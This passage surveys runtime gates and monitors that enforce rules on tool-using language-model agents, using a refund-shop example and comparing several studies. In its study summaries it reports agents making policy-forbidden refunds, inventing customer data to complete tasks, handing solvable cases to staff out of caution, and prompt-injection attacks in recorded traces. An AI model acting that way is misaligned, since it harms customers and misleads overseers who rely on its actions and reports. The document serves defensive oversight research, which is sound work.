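Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such gates, and later studies often compare their own systems with it. Each AgentSpec rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and a response. In the main example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a verified member of the user's family, the harness asks the user to confirm. R1 could look like this:

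```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !approved_for_this_order_and_amount
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the agent's request to pay, which comes before the payment happens. The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule applies only if every condition is true. If the agent asks to pay 260 euros for order 4417 but the manager has approved only 250, both conditions are true, so the harness stops the agent.

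Developers write the conditions as Python functions, so this rule is only as reliable as the function that looks up the approval. For R2, they also have to word the condition so that a failed lookup isn't mistaken for a finding that no refund was made. If the function returns "false" when the database is down, `already_refunded` would let the payment through, while `!confirmed_unrefunded` would block it.

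When the model proposes a forbidden action, AgentSpec lets the harness end the task, ask the user, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule the action would break and let it plan again. Asking the user makes sense when an assistant is spending that user's money. But when a customer asks a shop's assistant for a refund, the user is the customer, who would of course approve it, so the harness has to ask the manager instead.

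Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds | Tried to run 422 programs | The rules flagged 333 of these programs |
| Household robot | Ten kinds of hazard | Carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the kind | Carried out none |
| Household robot | Safe tasks | Completed 59% | Completed 54% |
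| Self-driving car | Eight scenarios taken from past failures | Broke a traffic law or got stuck | Complied in every run |

The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, although it stopped 333 out of 422, which is 79%. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code the instructions called for. Without those 58 programs, the share is 91%.

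These results show that handwritten rules can stop dangers known in advance. For example, one rule for the robot lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and forbids pouring onto anything else. That rule alone covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. The driving test is weaker evidence for agentic systems because the car's software doesn't use a language model.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, but it also gives 96% as the share of hazardous tasks stopped. Recall is that share, so the two figures conflict, and the lower one is safer to rely on. One generated rule banned all pouring. Others recognised only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples, and a rule generated from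 examples of bank refunds might likewise miss refunds given as store credit.

### When a gate gives a guarantee

AgentSpec's tests measure rates, while Ferrando proves when a gate gives a guarantee. Let L be the set of acceptable sequences of completed effects. In the shop, the effects are recorded approvals and payments. A sequence is in L if every refund above 200 euros has an earlier approval for the same order and amount, and no order is refunded more than once. The empty sequence is in L, and if a sequence is in L, so is every beginning of it. When an agent requests an effect x after the completed sequence u, the gate must decide whether ux, the sequence with x added, is in L.

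The proposition rests on four assumptions:

- Every effect passes through a gate.
- Checks and effects happen one after another, so the gate judges each request against what the system has actually completed.
- The gate rejects every request for which ux is not in L.
- If the gate rejects a request or breaks down, the effect does not happen.

If all four hold, the sequence of completed effects is in L at every moment of every execution.

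The proof is by induction. At the start nothing has happened, and the empty sequence is in L. Now suppose that the sequence so far, u, is in L and an agent requests x. If the gate rejects x, the effect doesn't happen and the sequence is still u. If the effect happens, the gate must have checked x against u and allowed it. The gate rejects x if ux is outside L, so ux must be in L. The sequence is therefore in L after any number of steps.

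Suppose the manager approves 260 euros for order 4417 and the agent pays it. If the agent then requests a second payment of 130 euros for the same order, the gate rejects it because it would break R2. The completed sequence still consists of one approval and one payment.

This proposition covers any safety property that a gate can decide, and the earlier argument about the shop's payment program is a special case of it. Both hold without any assumptions about the model.

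### How each assumption can fail

Some actions may bypass the shop's gate. If the gate checks bank payments but not store credit, an agent can issue 260 euros in credit without approval. Delegation creates a similar problem. Suppose the payment agent asks a payment provider's agent to make the refund. The shop's gate can hold the outgoing message, but it can't control what the provider's agent does after receiving it. The provider would need its own gate.

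Checks and effects may overlap in time. Suppose two copies of the payment agent each request a refund of 150 euros for order 4417:

| Step | Event | Refunds paid on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks request A and finds no earlier refund | 0 |
| 2 | The gate checks request B and finds no earlier refund | 0 |
| 3 | The shop pays request A | 1 |
| 4 | The shop pays request B | 2 |

Each verdict was correct when the gate gave it, but the shop has broken R2. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that found such races in ten open-source browser agents. In these agents, a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

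Ferrando points out that an ordered log of events doesn't solve the problem. The check and the payment must be one indivisible step. For instance, the database could reserve an order number before the shop pays and refuse a second reservation. The shop can still handle different orders at the same time, because R1 and R2 each concern a single order. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, for example because it timed out at the bank, the reservation should stay in place until the bank answers.

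The gate may also accept a request it should reject. If its code compares the order number but not the amount, an approval of 250 euros lets a payment of 260 through. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the check on every short sequence of events or, as in VeriGuard, by proving its code correct. Ferrando compared one monitor with a separately written program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events of six kinds. Their results always matched, though longer sequences could still expose a fault.

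Finally, a payment may go through even though the gate rejected it or broke down. Suppose the approvals database goes down on a Saturday and the gate gets no answer. Some systems "fail open", letting the action proceed so that work can continue. The shop's gate has to "fail closed" and refuse the payment, even though honest customers then wait until Monday. Even a correct rejection can't prevent the payment if it arrives after the harness has sent the money.

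### What the monitor has to see

A gate can't apply a rule if its monitor lacks the necessary information. Suppose the agent asks to pay 260 euros for order 4417. R1 permits the payment if the manager approved that amount for order 4417, but forbids it if the manager approved that amount only for order 4392. A monitor that receives only "approval recorded" and "large payment requested" can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't decide both correctly.

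Ferrando states the requirement precisely. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a history τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for it. The view is sufficient if, for any two histories that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that a correct monitor using only this view exists exactly when histories that look the same to it require the same answer. Otherwise, the gate can still be safe by rejecting every ambiguous request, but it will also reject some legitimate ones.

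Ferrando's test with an invented incident-response system shows that a monitor with missing information can allow forbidden actions or block permitted ones. The system needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. It made eight attempts to send a report, six of which broke this rule or another one about the report's content and destination. When the monitor could see both the approvals and the incident numbers, it made no mistakes. Without the incident numbers, it let through a report about incident B because there was an approval for incident A. When it could see only the reporting tool and not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

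A monitor can work with partial information. The shop's monitor, for example, can use a trusted record that the manager approved a certain order and amount, without receiving the manager's password. But leaving out events that seem irrelevant can change a rule's meaning. If an approval expires after six events and the monitor doesn't receive order look-ups, it counts too few events and treats an expired approval as current.

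### Attempts and completed effects

Suppose the payment agent requests a payment of 260 euros before the manager has decided, and the gate blocks the request. The manager later approves the payment, and the agent repeats the request. The log of attempts includes the unapproved request, but the completed effects include only the approval and then, if the gate allows the second request, the payment.

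The gate should allow a valid refund after an early request, because R1 is about payments. A monitor for the stricter rule "no agent ever requests an unapproved refund" would report a violation permanently after the early request, since nothing can undo the attempt. A gate that used this verdict would refuse every later refund, including valid ones. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It may suit a task that the shop wants to abandon after any violation, but it would be a poor way to handle an agent that asked too soon.

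Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would erase the record of earlier refunds, which R2 depends on. The shop should instead have the gate check each request against the completed effects and keep a separate log of attempts, so that staff can see when an agent repeatedly requests something forbidden.

Ferrando also used scripted actions to test two monitors, separately and together. One required a recent approval and backup before a repair, and forbade reports labelled as secret. The other checked where reports went and what they contained. Without monitors, all six unsafe actions went through. Each monitor alone let two through, and together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe actions. Valid requests still succeeded after earlier refusals. Because the actions were scripted, the test doesn't show how often a real model would attempt unsafe actions. A small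 Llama model chose the actions in only four further runs. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the experiments, which mainly show that the software can do what the proof requires.

### Why blocking can't secure R3

Blocking keeps events out of a trace, whereas R3 requires an event to occur. Refusing a payment never makes the shop answer a customer.

Ferrando's proof also doesn't work for R3, because it works only if every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. If L contained only sequences in which the shop has answered every accepted request, the gate would have to stop the service agent from accepting any request, since a request is still unanswered just after the agent accepts it. The shop would then satisfy R3 by never accepting anything. The refusal on day 13 therefore has to come from a program that acts on its own, not from the gate.

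### Contracts over sequences of actions

Some gates keep track of unfinished duties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks contracts written in a temporal logic for finite traces. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. In the shop, the assumption might be that the approvals service gives valid answers, and the guarantee might be that the agent makes large payments only with an approval. ContrAgent blocks the call if either fails and reports which one failed, so the team knows whether to look at the agent or the approvals service.

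If a contract requires a confirmation message after each refund, the checker treats the message as pending once the refund has gone out. It can't report a violation yet, since the message may still come. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything pending and records a violation if the agent still does nothing. For R3, this check could only detect a missing answer, and the shop would have to count the whole refund case as one session, because the coat may arrive days after the chat ends.

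One of the paper's example contracts forbids refunds before an approval and limits each refund to 42 dollars. If an agent asks for 50 dollars after the approval, the gate blocks the request before any money moves. This contract is weaker than R1 because a single approval permits any number of later refunds, as long as each is within the limit. To enforce R1, the shop would have to store the approved order and amount and require each large payment to match them, which ContrAgent's language allows.

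ContrAgent guarantees that it rejects calls it detects would permanently break a contract. This assumes that the harness reports every event accurately. For some formulas, the checker detects a permanent violation later than it could, so a forbidden call might get through first. A simple prohibition such as R1 should not have this problem.

The main evidence comes from SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly refused from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed. Putting the procedure in the prompt achieved 94%. With a weaker version of the model, prompting fell to 45% while ContrAgent stayed at 98%, as expected of a check that doesn't depend on the model. The test conditions were favourable because SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured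 form that is easy to turn into contracts. Xiao and Liu also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

### Checking while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call earlier, while the model is still generating it. Developers write rules such as "before the agent reads an order, it must have identified the customer who owns it". Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. Once the model has written a complete call, an SMT solver checks whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with that call added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call, returns to the point where the model chose the tool, and has it choose again. After too many failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

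Going back to an exact point in the model's output requires access to its token probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully provide. For their models, Agent-C has the model generate a whole new tool call. The guarantee is the same either way, because a call has no effect until the harness runs it. Going back is more efficient, and saved up to 54% of the output tokens with a small Qwen model.

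Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. But a run can also end in an error state with required calls missing, so Agent-C can't guarantee R3 either. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools. This is unrealistic for the shop, where the manager may withdraw an approval while another agent is working on the same order, so the payment program would still need its own indivisible check.

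Agent-C was tested on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, plus 17 added tasks in each area in which a simulated customer wants something forbidden. In one added retail task, the customer demands a PayPal refund for a purchase made by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund, though its instructions prohibited it. Without Agent-C, it complied with the policy in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but 24% of the added ones. With Agent-C, every model complied every time.

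The perfect score follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the software works, not that the formal rules captured everything in the written policy. In the same tests, AgentSpec raised a Qwen model's compliance on ordinary retail tasks from 38% to 84%. Part of the remaining gap may come from how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules. They argue that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the data behind the tools, but its conditions are Python functions, which could query a database.

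### Warnings learned from past runs

A gate acts when a forbidden request arrives, which may be too late for a car already heading towards a collision. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier runs to estimate whether an agent is likely to become unsafe. Developers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in the earlier runs and turns the counts into probabilities. During a run, it calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state and raises an alarm if that chance is below a threshold.

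For R1, this would be worse than an exact check, since a program can recognise an unapproved payment with certainty. It could be useful for the shop's 14-day deadline, which no gate can enforce. Suppose that in the past, unanswered cases had a 20% chance of getting an answer each day. If a case is still unanswered after day 9, five days remain, so the chance of missing the deadline is 0.8^5, or 33%, and the chance of meeting it is 67%. A monitor set to alert the manager when the chance of meeting the deadline falls below 70% would do so.

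This calculation makes the Markov assumption, that the future depends only on the current state and not on how the case got there. If the case is waiting because the manager is on holiday, 20% a day is far too high. The developers could add the holiday to the state, but only if they anticipated it.

ProbGuard's guarantee is statistical. With enough past runs, the estimated chance of staying safe is, for instance, within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. The researchers calculate that this accuracy would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household robot. They used 30 per task, so their experiments test whether the warnings are useful, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

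The robot behaved unsafely in 41% of runs without a monitor. ProbGuard reduced this to 14% by adding a warning to the prompt, though the model could still ignore the warning. Halting the robot at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 3%, but the robot then finished few of its tasks.

In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance. At the lowest threshold it raised no false alarms, but some warnings came less than half a second ahead. At the middle threshold, 75% of safe runs triggered an alarm. The earliest warning came 39 seconds ahead at the highest threshold, but every safe run also triggered an alarm there, so this result is weak evidence that ProbGuard can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

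### The time that checking takes

| Design | Time added | Conditions | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check | Whole runs took 10 to 25 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| AgenticRV | 0.3 milliseconds per tool call with one monitor, 0.9 with eight | Monitors that answer immediately | Ferrando |
| ContrAgent | 0.1 milliseconds per call | 38 to 65 contracts | Xiao and colleagues |
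| ProbGuard | Under 50 milliseconds per decision for the robot, about 100 for the car | Robot's probabilities calculated beforehand | Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues |
| Agent-C | 147 seconds per task | Tasks took 333 seconds without it | Kamath and colleagues |

Agent-C's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers whole conversations. In the same test, AgentSpec added 76 seconds per task, although its checks take milliseconds. The agent probably spends most of that time on what it does after a refusal, such as looking for another way to finish the task. For the shop, the check itself would be much faster than a single model response.

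### What a gate can't judge

A gate can establish that the manager approved 260 euros for order 4417, but not that the manager looked at the claim first. It will also allow an unwise payment that follows the rules. A refund of 150 euros needs no approval, and no rule mentions how the damage happened, so the gate will allow the refund even if the customer tore the coat on purpose.

Free text raises a similar problem. The warehouse agent's report that the coat has arrived can be well formed even if it is false. In one of Ferrando's tests, one monitor let a report through because it was wrongly labelled as free of secrets. The other monitor checked the text itself and stopped the report, but it could recognise only one exact string. Xiao and colleagues applied contracts to 571 recorded agent runs and identified 87% of the unsafe ones. Detecting the rest depended on the meaning of the text rather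 than the order of the actions.

A second language model can read the text, but it will sometimes make mistakes, so the shop has no guarantee. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy. With DynaGuard in place, the larger Qwen agent still broke the policy in 23% of ordinary retail tasks.

In their review, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. Their view of the guarantees is too pessimistic for a rule such as R1, because Ferrando's later proof covers runs of any length. It is fair for the task as a whole, since no gate guarantees that the right customer gets the right refund.

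The shop can still limit the cost of bad judgment by adding a rule that agents may make at most 50 refunds a day without the manager's approval. A gate can enforce this rule because it is a safety property. Each of these refunds is at most 200 euros, so unwise ones could cost the shop no more than 10,000 euros a day. All the payment agents would have to share one counter, updated by the gate in the same indivisible step as the payment.

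## Testing whether the constrained agent still completes its tasks

The shop's gate can guarantee that no refund above 200 euros goes out without approval, but not that a customer with a torn coat gets the refund. After a refusal, the payment agent may ask the manager and then pay correctly, or it may give up and leave the case unfinished. The shop has to test cases from start to finish to find out how often each happens.

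### Safe success in 100 refund cases

The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that end correctly and without a violation. For n tasks,

SSR = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

where rᵢ is 1 if task i ended correctly and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is 1 if the run broke at least one rule. If the customer's claim is invalid, the correct ending is a refusal.

Suppose the shop tests 100 cases with a gate that misses some forbidden requests, as a gate that relies on a language model might. The agents make 150 forbidden requests. The gate stops 141 (94%), and the other nine get through, each in a different case.

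| What happened | Cases | Correct, no violation | Correct, with a violation | Wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents requested nothing forbidden | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Gate stopped every forbidden request | 71 | 6 | 0 | 65 |
| A forbidden request got through | 9 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 7 | 75 |

The agents reach the right outcome in 25 cases but break a rule in seven of them, so the safe success rate is 18%.

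The 94% is the wrong figure for deciding whether to accept the system because it depends on how often the agents make forbidden requests. If one agent had repeated a refused request 100 more times, the gate would have stopped 241 of 250 requests, or 96%, with no benefit to any customer. A gate that refused every request would score 100%. The figure also makes nine breaches in 100 cases look like a good result.

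### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reported a similar gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. In the simplest design, the harness ran every tool call immediately. In the second, a planner chose the next step and a verifier could reject the resulting call. The third also gave the verifier the company's written rules. The same model played every role, and each combination of model and design ran every task three times, for 2,970 runs in total.

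The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything and get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. It also had to avoid inventing data, such as a customer number. The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
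| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but the agent completed its tasks safely more than 5% of the time in only one setting. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, part of which went to the planner.

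In the column without a verifier, safe success was already between 0% and 2.6%. Adding a verifier left it about the same or slightly higher, so enforcement did not cause the low rates.

Sah and colleagues explain the low figures by the agents' inability to recover. After a refusal, they say, the agent usually can't work out a permitted way to continue. More attempts would probably not help, because in the 28 runs where the verifier refused three times in a row, it gave the same reason each time. (The harness then let the last proposal through, which changed the outcome of only one run.)

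The paper's figures give this explanation limited support. Runs with no refusals or tool errors succeeded 21% of the time, and runs with refusals but no tool errors succeeded 19%, so the models did poorly on these tasks even when nothing blocked them. The reported 0% recovery from safety refusals for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on only three refusals.

The verifier's instructions may explain more. In one run without a verifier, a retail customer declined to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. The verifier would have approved this search too, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. An audit found invented data in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. As a better check, the researchers propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not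 appear in an earlier tool result.

### How certain the evidence is

This is one study of two fairly small models. Dantas and colleagues call its result the most consequential empirical finding among the 38 studies in their systematic review, but say it needs independent replication. They attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal. The original results don't establish that, since safe success was just as low when nothing refused the agents' calls.

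The review uses GRADE, a scale from medical research, to grade nine main claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing agents' behaviour. Seven get "very low", the lowest grade, and two get "moderate". A "very low" grade means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

When the review team repeated its search in September 2026, it found only 13 of the 38 studies again, along with ten eligible papers the first search had missed. Despite these gaps, the grades are a good reason not to apply any single percentage from this literature to a refund shop.

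### Agent-C's task results

Kamath and colleagues found that enforcement can raise the rate of safe success, meaning that the agent completes a task and follows the policy. They report this rate on τ-bench as "utility". They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec's rules and with DynaGuard, the language model that judges each call.

| Model and tasks | No gate | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
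| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | not tested | not tested | 42.8% |

Agent-C had full compliance in every row. Its designers attribute the higher task success to having the model choose again immediately after a forbidden call, whereas AgentSpec and DynaGuard only rejected the call with an error message in this test. For example, if the agent tries to open an order before identifying the customer, its next attempt may be the missing identity check.

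With the small Qwen3-8B model, Agent-C scored 42% on retail tasks when it went back to an exact point in the model's output, and 37% when it requested a whole new call. Without any gate, the model scored 11%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on control over individual tokens, and a team using a commercial model could probably get much of it.

Some of the gain also comes from how success is measured. An agent that completes a task but skips the identity check scores zero, but the same work counts as a success if a gate makes the agent do the check first. Qwen3-32B complied with the retail policy in only 38% of runs without a gate, which left many runs for a gate to correct. Sonnet 4.5 already complied in 93%, which may be why it gained only four points.

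A gate can also lower an agent's rate of safe success. In retail, DynaGuard raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 38% to 77% but cut its safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. The study doesn't report how many permitted calls DynaGuard refused, which a buyer would want to know.

### A verified plan and a gate

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines enforcement with planning. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, using prepared sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. A verification program checks that each tool call meets its conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. If a check fails, the model gets the error and repairs the plan, up to eight times. During the run, a monitor blocks forbidden calls and the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

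The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, which involves longer work with files and documents. The table shows results for the strongest model and one of the smaller ones. "Best other gate" is the highest result among AgentSpec, a language-model judge and a program that checks behavioural contracts.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Safe success, no gate | Best other gate | Soteria |
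|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

Soteria's runs contained no violations. The most striking result, Opus in retail, reflects caution more than safety. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a person. In one exchange request, it made 11 look-ups and gave up. It took the expected final action in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% under Soteria. The three other gates could not fix this and lowered its safe success to 30–39%.

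In an experiment on the airline tasks, the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, unverified plans gave a safe success rate of 32%. Verifying the plans left this unchanged, sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. The agent completed 62% of tasks, with or without violations, both before and after the monitor was added. The monitor therefore seems to have turned completions that broke a rule into completions that didn't.

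On Toolathlon, however, enforcing the rules reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30% without a gate to 19% with Soteria, although Opus had followed the rules in fewer than half of the tasks it completed without a gate. Many of these rules are also good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it.

Soteria's lead over a plain gate is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts to repair a plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, which may have favoured Soteria. As with Agent-C, perfect compliance doesn't show that the formal rules captured the whole written policy.

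### What recorded runs can and can't show

Running a new gate over old traces avoids the cost of testing with live agents. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using two public collections. AgentDojo contains runs with and without prompt injection, and STAC contains 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules in temporal logic, such as one that forbids a payment without an earlier approval, and used an existing monitor to check the traces against them.

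The rules flagged 72% of the STAC attacks and 70% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. AgentDojo has only one user message per run, so nobody can approve anything during a run, and the payment rule flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs.

A more exact rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. In banking, it caught 70% of attacks, down from 79% under the general payment rule, but it flagged 6 of the 25 harmless runs (24%) instead of 11 (44%). That sample is small, but the direction is convincing because the same change appeared when the researchers pooled 700 harmless runs from many models.

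These figures measure only what a gate would have refused. Suppose an old trace shows the payment agent paying 260 euros, then asking for approval, then writing to the customer. A gate would have stopped the payment, so the rest of the trace can't show what the agent would have done next. It might have asked for approval and then paid properly, split the payment in two, or told the customer that the refund was impossible. The 29% is therefore not a rate of lost tasks, nor is the 70% a rate of prevented attacks. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

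Xiao and colleagues prove that, for ContrAgent, checking a finished trace finds a violation exactly when the online check would have found one in the same trace, provided the contract's assumption holds and its guarantee is a safety property. The proof applies to a fixed trace, so it doesn't cover what happens after a gate blocks an action and changes the trace.

Old recordings can still be used to find wrongful refusals without running an agent. If staff know that the first request a new gate refuses in a trace was legitimate, the gate was wrong to refuse it. The shop could check thousands of past refunds this way in an afternoon, then test with live agents.

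### Why the results differ

The live studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because the verifier in the study by Sah and colleagues lowered safe success only slightly, if at all. But enforcement helped much more in some studies than in others. Model size can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen3-8B reached 42% in retail with Agent-C and is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues tested.

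The quality of the gate's decisions probably matters most. Kamath and colleagues tested different gates on the same model, and safe success in retail ranged from 10% with a language-model judge to 53% with exact rules. Sah and colleagues used a small model as the judge, whose instructions exempted the searches in which agents used invented names.

Whether the agent can complete its task also depends on the type of rule. If a rule requires an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, the agent can do that step and continue. But if the customer wants something forbidden, no permitted call will satisfy the request, and the agent has to recognise that it should refuse. In one airline task, a traveller insisted on a full refund for a ticket that didn't qualify. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the policy and offered to transfer the traveller to a person, which counted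 as a success.

The agent also needs to know what it may do instead. If the message is only "rejected", the agent has to guess, whereas Soteria shows it the remaining steps of a plan. For the shop, the refusal could read "No approval for 260 euros on order 4417. Ask the manager." *Safe Under Budget?* reports that web agents using a model with 7 billion parameters sometimes completed tasks with unsafe side effects when they had too few chances to verify.

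Some of the difference may come from the tests. Sah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to play the customer, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two teams also defined violations differently. Nobody has yet varied all these factors one at a time.

### An acceptance test for the shop

The shop should run the same cases with and without the gate and report violations, wrongful refusals, delay and safe success together, because a bad system can score well on any one of the first three. A system that pays nobody has no violations, one that pays everybody has no wrongful refusals, and one that refuses instantly causes no delay. Safe success is harder to inflate, but it counts an unanswered request and a double payment as equally bad.

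Suppose the test has 300 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, and gives these invented results:

| Figure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that broke R1 or R2 | 34 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Safe success, valid claims | 246 of 300 | 261 of 300 |
| Safe success, invalid claims | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrongful refusals | 30 of 300 | 39 of 300 |
| Median time to an answer | 2 hours | 3 hours |

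Wrongful refusals here include valid claims that the system never answers or needlessly passes to staff. With the gate, safe success rose from 82% to 88% overall, but nine more customers with valid claims got no money. Anyone given only the safe success rate would see no drawback to the gate. Without the gate, the agents paid 24 valid claims in a way that broke a rule. If the other valid claims ended as before, the agents now pay 15 of those 24 properly and don't pay the other nine.

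The team should read those nine traces. If the gate blocked a permitted payment, the fault is in the rule or its data. If it correctly blocked an early payment and the agent then gave up, a clearer refusal message may be enough. Because agents vary from run to run, the team should repeat each case several times before attributing a small difference to the gate.

The program that counts violations should be separate from the gate and read the payment records directly. Otherwise, an error in the gate's rules will also hide the violations it causes. The shop should also report the slowest 5% of cases, and count unfinished cases as late instead of leaving them out.

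The limits for safe success, wrongful refusals and delay are business decisions, which the shop should make before it sees the results. The limit for violations of R1 and R2 has to be zero, because the gate is supposed to make them impossible. Even one violation in the test means that an assumption behind the guarantee is false, and the shop should not accept the system until it knows which one.

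## Stopping, recovering and changing a running system

Once the refund system is in service, servers will crash, staff will sometimes need to stop the agents, and a new model will eventually replace the one the shop tested. Engineers have long had techniques for recovering from crashes in distributed systems, where software runs across many machines. Most of these techniques also work for agents, but unlike a conventional program, a language model may write a different request when it retries one that failed.

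### A crash after the payment

Suppose the manager has approved a 260-euro refund for order 4417. The bank pays it, but the payment agent's server crashes before the shop records the payment. After the restart, the shop's database shows no refund, so a naive retry would pay the customer again.

An idempotency key makes a repeated request take effect only once. A shop sends a label such as "refund-4417" with its payment request, and the bank that receives it stores the label with the result. If a request with the same label arrives again, the bank returns the stored result without paying again.

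| Step | Naive retry | Retry with a key |
|---|---|---|
| The shop requests 260 euros | The bank pays | The bank pays and stores the key |
| The server crashes | The shop has no record of the payment | The shop has no record of the payment |
| The shop repeats the request | The bank pays again, which breaks R2 | The bank recognises the key and returns the first result |
| The shop records the result | One refund recorded, 520 euros paid | One refund recorded, 260 euros paid |

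A gate that reserves the order number before paying would also prevent the second payment, but the case would be stuck until someone found out what the bank had done. With a key, the shop can safely repeat the request to find out.

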